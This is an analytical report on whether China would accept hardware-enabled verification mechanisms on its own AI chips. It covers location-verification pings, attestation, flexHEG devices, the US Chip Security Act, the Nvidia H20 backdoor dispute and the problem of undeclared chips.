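# Would China accept hardware-enabled governance mechanisms on its own AI chips?

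## On-chip mechanisms and the US bill to require them

AI chips are the specialised processors on which developers train and run large AI models. Training one of the most advanced models can take more than 100,000 of them. Some researchers and legislators want to use these chips as a point of control because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make well, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. They propose on-chip mechanisms, which are features built into an AI chip, or attached to it, that report on its use or limit it. Much of the literature calls these "hardware-enabled mechanisms".

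Most of the proposals were written for American chips. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) rest part of their case on a supply chain concentrated in a few firms: Nvidia for design, TSMC for fabrication, and ASML and some others for manufacturing equipment. Nearly all of these firms are in the United States or countries friendly to it, so Washington can, in principle, require a feature in every advanced chip the supply chain produces. But US export controls keep the best of those chips out of China, and Chinese companies, led by Huawei, increasingly design and make their own. A condition on American exports does not affect a Huawei chip in a Chinese data centre. For on-chip mechanisms to support an AI agreement between the two countries, China would have to accept them on chips that it controls from design to disposal.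 Whether it would, and on what terms, depends a good deal on the mechanism and on who reads the results.

### How the mechanisms work

Legislators discuss location verification more than any other on-chip mechanism. Usually, the manufacturer gives each chip a secret cryptographic key at the factory and keeps a matching public key. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. The server checks the signature to confirm that this particular chip replied, and measures how long the reply took.

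The rest is arithmetic. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 400 km, out and back, so the chip lies within 200 km of the server. Each further millisecond of round trip adds 100 km to the possible distance. The true distance will usually be shorter, because cables take detours and the equipment needs time of its own. (A radio link through air is faster than fibre, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious checker would draw the circle at 300 km.)

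A chip's owner can delay its reply to a ping but cannot speed it up, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near the server that sent the ping. A slow reply proves very little, because a 25-millisecond reply could come from a chip about 2,500 km away or from one across the street whose owner held back the answer. A ping can therefore show that a chip is close to a server in another country, and so not in China, but it cannot show that a chip is in China if its owner wants to hide that.

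*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a smuggling case that shows how location verification could help. A smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, and installed them in a local data centre for inspectors to see before shipping them to China. Regular pings from a server in Kuala Lumpur would have been harder to fool than a single inspection, because Shenzhen is roughly 2,500 km away and no reply from there could arrive in under about 25 milliseconds. Investigators would have learned that the chips had moved or stopped responding, though not where they were. The smuggler's best remaining option would have been to extract the chips' keys and leave a machine in Malaysia to sign replies in their place.

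Whoever runs the landmark servers learns which chip replied and roughly how far away it can be, but not what work it is doing. They cannot use the test to stop that work.

Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity, software or workload. When the chip starts up, a protected part of it computes a fingerprint of the software about to run. It combines the fingerprint with a random number from the checker, so that nobody can replay an old answer, and signs the result. The checker compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. Attestation is already routine in some settings. According to CNAS, Google uses it to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Attesting to a workload is more ambitious, because the chip would have to keep and sign a trustworthy record of, for example, how much computation a training run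 has used. O'Gara and colleagues hope for reports on computation, data and training methods that do not expose the model or the data themselves, but they present this as a research programme with open problems. The checker learns whatever the designers put in the report but, as with location verification, cannot stop the chip.

An operating licence lets its issuer stop a chip. The licence is a digital key that the chip needs to run at full function, and a meter on the chip counts operations against the licence's limit. When the chip reaches that limit, it slows down or shuts off until its owner loads a new licence. The issuer may learn nothing about where the chip is or what it computes, but can still stop it by not renewing the licence. A kill switch, by contrast, lets someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely by sending it a command. The difference probably matters little to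 an owner who fears being cut off in a crisis.

Another design limits how many chips can exchange data at high speed, so a buyer cannot join them into a cluster large enough to train a frontier model. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) would pair each chip with an open-source, updatable processor that checks compliance with agreed rules.

All of these mechanisms are vulnerable because the person with the strongest reason to defeat them has the chip and can take it apart. CNAS notes that makers of commercial versions do not usually design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. A state that owns the chips would be the best-resourced kind of attacker.

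*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared ways to check chips' locations on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It rated pings and physical inspections as the most feasible, ahead of other geolocation tools, inventory software, video inspections and having owners mail chips in. Pings cost less than inspections and scale better, so CSET favours a central ping system, with inspectors following up the leads. It expects a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and a moderate benefit, in the form of leads for investigators and extra expense for smugglers. It adds that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

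To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that a trusted third party run the landmark and reporting servers, with certification from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that handles export controls. This makes sense for an American regulator worried about leaving the job to chip sellers, but the Chinese government would see the third party as a body that answers to the US Commerce Department.

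### Whose chips, and who reads the reports

The same timing test or signed report can be used in three different political arrangements. In a unilateral mechanism, one country requires the feature on chips it sells abroad and alone controls the reports. In a reciprocal mechanism, two or more countries accept it on their own chips under the same rules. In a domestic mechanism, a government requires and runs it on chips in its own country, with no foreign access. Chinese anger at a unilateral mechanism is weak evidence of how Beijing would receive a reciprocal one. A domestic Chinese scheme, however thorough, would not show that China was willing to accept foreign access.

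A system that catches chip smugglers could not be made to check a treaty with just some adjustments, because the two tasks require different information. A smuggling check starts from the seller's record of each chip, its buyer and its approved address. The regulator wants to know whether the chip is still at that address, and a fast reply to a ping confirms that it is.

Verifying a treaty would mean checking whether a whole country has kept within a limit, for example on the size of training runs. Location checks would add little, because Chinese chips are supposed to be in China and a quick reply to a server in Shanghai would only confirm that they are. The other side would want a trustworthy account of what the chips have been computing. It would also want some assurance about undeclared chips, which a country has not reported and which may lack the mechanism. Pings and signatures cover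 only declared chips and can't expose a chip that never received a key, yet the treaty's success depends partly on those undeclared chips.

With Chinese chips, the inspected country would also control the factory. The US can oversee how keys are installed in the American chips it exports, but China would install the keys in its own chips and could keep copies of them or make extra chips without keys. American inspectors would have to rule out both, and Chinese inspectors would have the same worry about Nvidia.

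A customs investigator can treat a chip that stops replying as a lead, and at worst wastes a trip checking it. Under an agreement between two governments, the same failure could be a breach, so they would need to settle in advance how long repairs may take and who may visit to inspect the chip.

### The Chip Security Act

The American bill that would require such checks is unilateral. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), led by Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, dates from 8 May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version, the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a week later with seven co-sponsors. Four of the eight sponsors are Democrats. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to have location verification in place, according to the legislative news site Legis1.

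The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text on 26 March 2026. The recorded vote was 42–0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from Bill Huizenga's office, and the congressional action line reproduced in Congress Docket's *Various Measures*, which says the committee ordered the bill reported "by the Yeas and Nays: 42 - 0", meaning by roll call. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, but it was published about two hours after the session opened. House committees often take a voice vote first and a recorded vote later in the day, so the story may predate the roll call.

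The substitute gives Commerce a year instead of the original's 180 days. It also loosens the requirements, so the checks must detect illegal diversion only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, points out that the "periodic" audits in the text need not be random or at short notice, so an owner who expects an audit can move chips beforehand.

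The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga drafted in late June for the annual defence bill, contains a fuller version of the scheme. It differs from the committee's text in at least one way, tying the requirement to Commerce's own recommendations instead of using the "practicable" wording. Commerce would report to Congress within 210 days, propose a rule within 270 and issue the final rule within a year. Two years after enactment, and annually for three years after that, it would assess whether to strengthen the mechanisms. It would then have up to two more years to require the stronger ones, so the first of them could lawfully take about four years from enactment.

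The amendment permits four kinds of check:

- periodic audits or inventories on site, at the buyer's approved address;
- periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other method that Commerce finds can show, with significant confidence, that nobody has diverted the chip.

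Only the pings are clearly an on-chip mechanism. "Attestation" here means a company vouching for its inventory, not a chip signing a report about itself. Under another clause, the law does not direct Commerce to require location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. Exporters might therefore comply without any new chip features, and the bill alone would do little to produce the sturdier hardware that a treaty would need.

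The bill would not order the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, but it would not forbid the department from requiring one either. Under its wording, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A neighbouring line leaves the department's other enforcement powers under export-control law unchanged. The later assessments must also look at methods for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips, which goes beyond establishing where they are.

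Two more clauses matter for China's own chips. One clarifies that the law does not direct Commerce to apply any requirement to chips inside the United States, so foreign owners would face requirements that the law does not impose on domestic ones. The other requires Commerce to assess each year how foreign AI chips compare with American ones, and lets it waive the rules if they unduly burden US competitiveness and enough foreign chips without such mechanisms are on the market. The drafters plainly foresaw that rival chips might escape the scheme, and they responded by letting Commerce relax the rules for American sellers rather than by trying to bring the rivals in.

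The bill would cost the government little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the extra work under the committee's text would take ten full-time staff and about $12 million over 2026–2031. That covers administration at the Commerce Department but not what chipmakers and data centres would spend on the checks themselves.

The sponsors' case is mostly about smuggling. A week before the committee vote, US prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, argued in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that if America exports advanced chips, it needs confidence that the Chinese military will not get them. Huizenga presented the bill as scaling up good security practice,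 in line with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, said it would protect American jobs and deny adversaries computing power. Under the June amendment, Commerce may also recommend looser export rules for chips that carry the mechanisms. Mast called the measure part of "winning the AI Arms Race", and none of these arguments is about mutual restraint.

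As of 5 December 2026 the bill is not law, but it is closer than it has ever been. In mid-July, lawmakers were moving to put three China-focused export measures into the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, a step that Beijing attacked, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). A letter on the site of American Compass, a conservative think tank, lists the Chip Security Act among three provisions reportedly in a package of changes to the Senate's version. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a slate of chip bills, a shift that Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays from Politico. Faisal's *US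 Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval leaders needed to attach three such bills, and cites a Bloomberg report that the final text could appear within days. These are very probably the three provisions listed in the letter. Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act would likely become law if the final text included it.

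### What the chip industry says

Nvidia objected to built-in controls on 5 August 2025, days after Chinese regulators had summoned it over suspected backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to reach or control a chip. Its chief security officer, David Reber, said in a statement that Nvidia's chips do not have kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. The company argued that any hacker or hostile state that found a control built for a government could use it too, and that users cannot remove a flaw in hardware. It cited the Clipper chip, a US government design of the 1990s that gave officials a built-in way to read private communications. Researchers soon found weaknesses in it. Nvidia rejected the comparison with phone features such as remote wiping, because the phone's owner chooses and controls those. It also warned that built-in controls would damage trust in American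 technology.

This argument is strong against kill switches but weaker against a ping that runs in software, reveals a rough distance and cannot turn anything off. It still applies to some extent, because a ping system needs protected keys and firmware that responds to outside requests. Huizenga's amendment also directs Commerce to study whether the stronger mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, also objected to the bill in March 2026. Rehman suspects that pressure from the association led to the longer deadlines, but says this is only an assumption.

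Nvidia's private view may have been milder than its public one. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who co-sponsored the House bill from the start, has said that the company privately called the measures feasible. His account deserves some caution because he is a sponsor of the bill describing private remarks by an opponent. Nvidia could also have considered the measures feasible but undesirable.

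Nvidia's later conduct fits Foster's account. On 30 November 2026 it decided to require certain foreign cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for monitoring fleets of its chips in data centres. In doing so, Nvidia accepted that it can make monitoring a condition for some customers abroad. That makes it harder to argue that the idea is unworkable and shifts the argument towards who sets the terms and holds the data. The requirement depends on Nvidia's own sales, so Nvidia cannot impose it on a Chinese cloud company that runs on Huawei chips.

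## The case that China could accept a reciprocal mechanism

The argument that Beijing might accept a mechanism on its own chips is fairly recent and does not come from the two January 2024 reports that much of the later literature draws on.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) is mainly about American exports. It names export enforcement as an especially promising near-term use, and its recommendations treat China as a market for controlled chips, where some lower-risk customers might get easier licences if the chips had security features. It presents international agreements as a later use, for which the mechanisms could provide "a trustworthy verification platform". But CNAS recommends diplomacy with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan, Britain and the European Union, reasoning that only the allied countries that control the supply chain need to coordinate. This leaves out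 the chips China makes for itself and whether China would consent.

The other report, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* from the research organisation RAND, has a similar scope. According to its abstract, as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, it deals with export-control objectives and limits on "U.S.-designed" chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the RAND report's two mechanisms. One cuts a chip to 1% of its performance when its operating licence expires, and the other limits which other chips it can exchange data with at high speed. A seller could impose either on a foreign buyer, but we can't infer from either what China would accept on a Huawei chip.

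### Six layers of verification

Gabriel Kulp and Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the RAND paper, took up mutual verification the following year in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that extreme shared risks "can motivate even rival powers to cooperate", though perhaps only if each can check the other. It describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own if states built it fully.

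| Layer | What the checker relies on | Must the checker trust the other side's AI chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what the chips ran | Yes |
| Network taps | Attached devices that log a sample of the data passing between chips | No, but it must trust the taps |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices, plus reruns of declared work on secured chips | No, but it must trust the sensors and the secured chips |
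| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | No |
| Interviews | Staff who give violations away under questioning | No |
| National intelligence | Spying, including on communications and computers | No |

Baker and colleagues are doubtful about the built-in features, partly because in a US–China agreement each side would distrust the other's chip designers and factories. Flaws in finished hardware are also hard to repair. Replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors avoid many of these problems because engineers can attach them to existing chips and design them for security alone. The most comprehensive network taps are an exception, since they would require changes to the proprietary hardware that connects the chips.

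Chinese industry has already done some work on the built-in features. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the firms that have built or announced a form of confidential computing, which lets a chip process protected data for an agreed purpose without exposing the data to the chip's operator.

### How a flexHEG would work

The flexHEG, which Baker and colleagues class as a network tap, is the proposal that goes furthest in trying to win both sides' trust. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 memo, argued that governments can impose safety rules on AI only if they can give assurance that nobody could break them. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed the idea further for ARIA, a British government research agency, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). Ideally, they write, a neutral inspector would report only whether a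 country had complied. They doubt that the major powers could agree on an inspector, so they propose hardware that would "act as a trusted third party".

Suppose the United States and China have agreed that no training run may exceed 10²⁶ operations, and a Chinese company trains a model on 10,000 chips. Each chip sits in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which counts the chip's operations and signs the count with a secret key. The guarantee processors send each other their signed counts over encrypted links, add them up, and issue a signed statement that the run stayed under the limit. If the true total was 6 × 10²⁵, the American checker learns only that it was below 10²⁶. The model and the training data also stay private.

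The enclosure protects the key by wiping the chip's secrets if it detects cutting or probing. Without the key, the device can no longer sign anything. The enclosure could also blow tiny fuses that ruin the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, which matters to a government that fears a kill switch.

Anyone could read the design and the code, which might build on open-source security projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. Governments could change the rules through software updates, without replacing the chips. In the multilateral version, key states or a large majority of members would have to sign each change. The processor might block the chip if its owner went, say, three months without installing an update.

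That last feature could work as a kill switch, because a government that refused to sign updates could let other countries' chips lapse. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest longer update lifetimes when members disagree, and a baseline set of rules to fall back on. A simpler answer is a flexHEG that verifies but does not enforce. It could not stop a chip, so other governments would have to respond to a violation by ordinary means such as sanctions. Ansari notes that Petrie and colleagues no longer think the original vision of fully automatic on-device checks is likely to be feasible, partly because states would see it as a violation of sovereignty. It is much easier to imagine China accepting the verification-only version.

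### Checking hardware from the other side's factories

Publishing a chip's design gives little assurance if the factory builds something else. Ansari considers a backdoor added at the factory a more serious threat from a state than tampering with finished chips, because altering thousands of chips one by one would cost too much, while a factory backdoor would affect a whole production run.

The two countries would first need a design they both trusted. They could review an existing one in detail or develop a new one together, with each side justifying its choices to the other. Aarne and Petrie favour joint development for the enclosure, because experts find physical defences harder to verify afterwards than code or circuit logic. Suspicion has some basis, and they mention speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards.

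If the countries could not cooperate even that far, each could build its own guarantee processor, and every device would contain both. The device would lock if their outputs differed, so a backdoor in one processor would not be enough to cheat. Aarne and Petrie think buyers could bear the added overhead, for example if it rose from 5% to 10%. The two countries would still need an enclosure they both trusted, perhaps made of two nested enclosures, one built by each side.

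During manufacturing, representatives of each bloc would work in the factory, which would also have security cameras, and finished processors would go to randomly chosen, independent test sites. Inspectors would also take a random sample, perhaps one device in 1,000, test it rigorously and image at least some of the chips in detail. At that rate, if a factory slips *n* compromised devices into production, the chance that at least one lands in the sample is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The chance is under 10% for 100 compromised devices, 63% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000. Sampling therefore works better against cheating on large training runs, which requires many compromised chips, than against model theft, which may require only one.

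The calculation assumes that inspectors will recognise a bad device when they examine it. This requires matching a scanned chip to its published design, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

Chips already in service would need retrofitting. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think engineers could probably design and test one version of flexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues describe a cruder first version, in which a custom network card replaces the guarantee processor for a whole server, and locks, seals and cameras replace the enclosure. Aarne and Petrie hope only that owners could send back "some fraction" of older chips. Retrofitting Huawei's servers would presumably require Huawei's help and its technical documents.

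### Would the bargain hold?

The case that China could accept a reciprocal mechanism rests on four premises: China shares some of the risks, it would gain checks on American developers in return, it could keep its secrets, and it could inspect everything it had to trust. The technical literature covers the last two much more than the first two. Scher and Thiergart ask how the United States and China could verify a bilateral agreement, but explicitly assume "substantial political will".

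In a simple model by Petrie and colleagues, shared risk holds an agreement together if uncoordinated AI development carries at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, a country that breaks out of the agreement has at most a 75% chance of winning the race, and winning is not much more than 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power. At those thresholds, breaking out is worth roughly the same as staying in. If the agreement is worth 1, a win 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe 0, then breaking out is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1. For a country that gives itself only an even chance of winning, breaking out is worth about 0.7, so the side that thinks it is behind has more reason to stay in.

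These inputs are beliefs, however, and Beijing's may differ. Baker and colleagues say that the Chinese government has backed away from stricter AI safety proposals amid talk that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. A government that believes this would assign a low number to the risk of catastrophe and a high number to the benefit of winning.

The promise of checks on American developers is the least secure of the four premises because it depends on Washington. The Chip Security Act is aimed at exports, and none of these proposals comes with an American offer to accept the device at home. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips and attributes about 1.12 million of them to China. American companies own far more, so a reciprocal scheme would expose many more American chips to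 Chinese checks than Chinese chips to American checks, which makes the bargain attractive to Beijing but hard to sell in Washington.

Petrie and colleagues hope that Washington would reach a reciprocal mechanism in stages. Demand for better security and US export rules would fund the first devices, and a serious AI incident might then persuade governments to adopt them widely. In 2025, the Trump administration rescinded one rule they counted on, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework. A device that began as an American export control would also have a bad reputation in Beijing. Relief from the chip bans might help. Baker and colleagues suggest that checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace bans on whole countries, which would give China something concrete in exchange.

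Proponents have a more detailed answer on secrecy. Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers on which the checker reruns samples of declared work. The checker supplies and secures the machines. The inspected country controls the room around them, searches people as they leave, blocks radio signals and lets out only a little information, such as a pass or a fail. This relies more on physical control than on trust in the other side's chips, and it seems sound in principle. Confidential computing inside the AI chips is less reliable. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions and related security hardware.

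Full inspection is possible in theory, but it would demand a lot from both sides. Petrie and colleagues expect that all relevant chip factories would need monitoring, to stop anyone from making chips without the device. American inspectors in a Chinese factory would learn much of what US export-control officials want to know about its progress. Chinese inspectors would need access to TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which make most of the advanced chips that American companies use.

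### Undeclared chips

A flexHEG reports only on the chip it is attached to. Suppose a country has a million AI chips and 50,000 of them escape coverage. If each performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of an H100, and runs at 40% of capacity for 90 days, the total is

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

That is enough for a very large training run, and more than 15 times the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. So 95% coverage would not be enough to enforce a limit of 10²⁵, which about 3,200 hidden chips, or 0.3% of the million, could reach in the same 90 days. A higher limit is easier to enforce, because the 50,000 chips would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁷, the highest training cap that Koopmanschap and Barten found in treaty proposals.

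Hiding 50,000 chips is difficult but plausible. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, by their cooling equipment. The cooling for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state is actively hiding its facilities. A state could also split the work among smaller sites, though nobody has shown that training across widely scattered sites can keep up with the frontier.

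China may also have chips it would rather not declare. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates that over a million downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets, and an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. Declaring such chips might expose the suppliers, so an agreement would probably need some form of amnesty.

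Proponents reply that inspectors should track chips from the factory instead of searching for the buildings that house them. If every new chip enters a registry, the stock of hidden chips can only shrink and age. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible today because so few companies can make advanced chips, but they do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. That gap matters most for Chinese factories that supply Chinese buyers.

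Baker and colleagues also rely on people to reveal a secret project. Such a project needs engineers, builders and suppliers, any of whom might talk. OpenAI credited 287 contributors on GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. Baker and colleagues concede that this protection weakens as AI does more of the work, and AI's share has grown quickly since they wrote.

Aarne and Petrie add that whoever has the most computing power will probably stay ahead of any hidden project and can use that lead to prepare defences. This argument is persuasive if the agreement lets declared developers keep advancing under safety rules, but it fails if the agreement caps everyone's training runs, because a cheat's hidden model could then be the most capable in the world.

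### How ready the technology is

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms in April 2026 and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature. Governments could use physical inspections now and software-based location checks in the near term. FlexHEG verification, on-chip metering and hardware off-switches still require research and development, which on Ansari's scale means they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. A system that requires several governments to approve a training run cryptographically before it starts is speculative.

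Ansari repeats an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that the chips would take another 4 years to spread widely. AI may shorten the design work, but it would do less to speed up the replacement of chips in data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is more hopeful. It judges that states could verify AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. This would require adding special-purpose hardware and building a data centre that both sides have verified.

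Ansari also warns that the time to act is limited, because governments can require these features only while a few companies dominate chipmaking. This applies mainly to mechanisms that one country imposes on others. A reciprocal scheme would depend on China's consent, so Chinese progress in chipmaking would not rule it out. But each year of delay would add more chips to find, register and refit.

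Scher and Thiergart point out that more access can often make up for immature technology. Two governments that wanted an agreement soon could send inspectors to count chips and install cameras. But they would have to let foreign officials into their data centres, which is much more intrusive than receiving a signed statement from a chip.

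## The case that China would refuse

Sceptics argue from Beijing's treatment of American chips that it will not let Americans check chips made by Huawei. Chinese regulators treated even the prospect of location tracking as a security threat, and the government has since kept out most of the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could legally buy.

Tang and Tran (2026) make the most general version of this argument in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They argue that monitoring conditions on chips or cloud services make a country worry about espionage and give it a reason to rely on computing power it controls, even if Washington intends the conditions as narrow safeguards. Each extra layer of conditions may also shorten the time in which American companies have any influence over Chinese AI. These conditions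 are unilateral, so the sceptics' case depends on whether the argument also applies to a reciprocal mechanism.

### The H20 summons

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, to comply with US export rules. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and reversed that decision in mid-July. Asia Times describes the reversal as part of a trade in which China resumed exports of rare earth minerals, though China's commerce ministry denied asking for the chip's return. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) reports that Chinese scepticism about the chip rose sharply after two members of Trump's cabinet said publicly that it was not advanced and that selling it could curb Huawei's growth.

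On 21 July the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned on WeChat that the makers of some foreign chips might have deliberately built in backdoors. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. The same week, the White House's AI Action Plan proposed exploring location verification to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern".

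The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on 31 July and told it to explain the risk of backdoors in the H20 chip and submit supporting documents. The CAC said it did so because American lawmakers had called for tracking features on exported chips and unnamed American AI experts had said that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. It cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, each of which lets regulators summon a company when they find significant risks.

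Nvidia's summons to the H20 meeting was not a penalty, and experts in TMTPOST's *Nvidia Denies Backdoors in H20 AI Chips* described the meeting as early-stage supervision. Geopolitechs puts the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. Nvidia had more to fear from a formal cybersecurity review. Micron, an American memory chip maker, failed one in May 2023, less than two months after it began, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products.

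Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 1 August a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" demanded "convincing security proofs", according to Dunya News' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, points out that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's flagship newspaper, never printed the commentary, though news outlets around the world attributed it to the paper. One of the paper's commentary editors posted it on WeChat with a chatty video and without the byline the paper uses for the leadership's settled views. The China Media Project reads the post as an attempt to intimidate Nvidia.

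On 10 August 2025, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV called Nvidia's H20 chip neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. Two days later, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had spent weeks sending companies notices discouraging them from using the chip, especially for government or national security work.

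There appears to be no public technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20. The CAC's statement contained no test results and relied on what American politicians wanted and what American experts thought possible. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reported that the CAC had "asserted" a backdoor vulnerability, which is a stronger claim than the statement made. Chinese commentators also argued from what was possible. Wang Xinxi, a technology columnist quoted by Asia Times, wrote that Nvidia "may have already added" tracking, because its chips have encrypted areas that could hide a backdoor. Outsiders cannot easily disprove this, so Nvidia's denials were unlikely to settle the matter.

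The CAC had a point about feasibility. Tang and Tran report that Nvidia has developed software that can show which country a chip is in. The software appeared to work only on the Blackwell generation, which is newer than the H20, and Nvidia says the software cannot disable a chip.

### Chinese chips and the H200

In November 2025 the government went beyond discouragement and required new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today. Regulators ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. As reported, the rule is based on where a chip comes from, so Nvidia could not satisfy it by proving that its chips were safe.

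Washington then offered China a much better chip. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A rule allowing case-by-case licences followed in January. Its monitoring conditions require sellers to identify the chips' users, including remote users.

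Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the rule would let Chinese buyers have just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. They also give an estimate that the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20. Compared with Huawei's Ascend chips, the best-known Chinese alternative, the H200 has more mature software, connects better in large clusters and does more computing per watt, though the gap narrows on systems that engineers have tuned for Chinese hardware. Wang argued in 2025 that Huawei's Ascend 910B already had more raw computing power than the H20, but that Chinese companies still bought Nvidia chips for their bandwidth and software.

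Beijing let very few H200s in. Officials reportedly approved some purchases only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, under a 70:30 ratio. In July 2026 the government told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers if they explained why Chinese chips would not meet their needs. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) quotes analysts who saw this as a way to ease a shortage of training chips while domestic chipmakers caught up. The total might stay below 200,000, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips,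 most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

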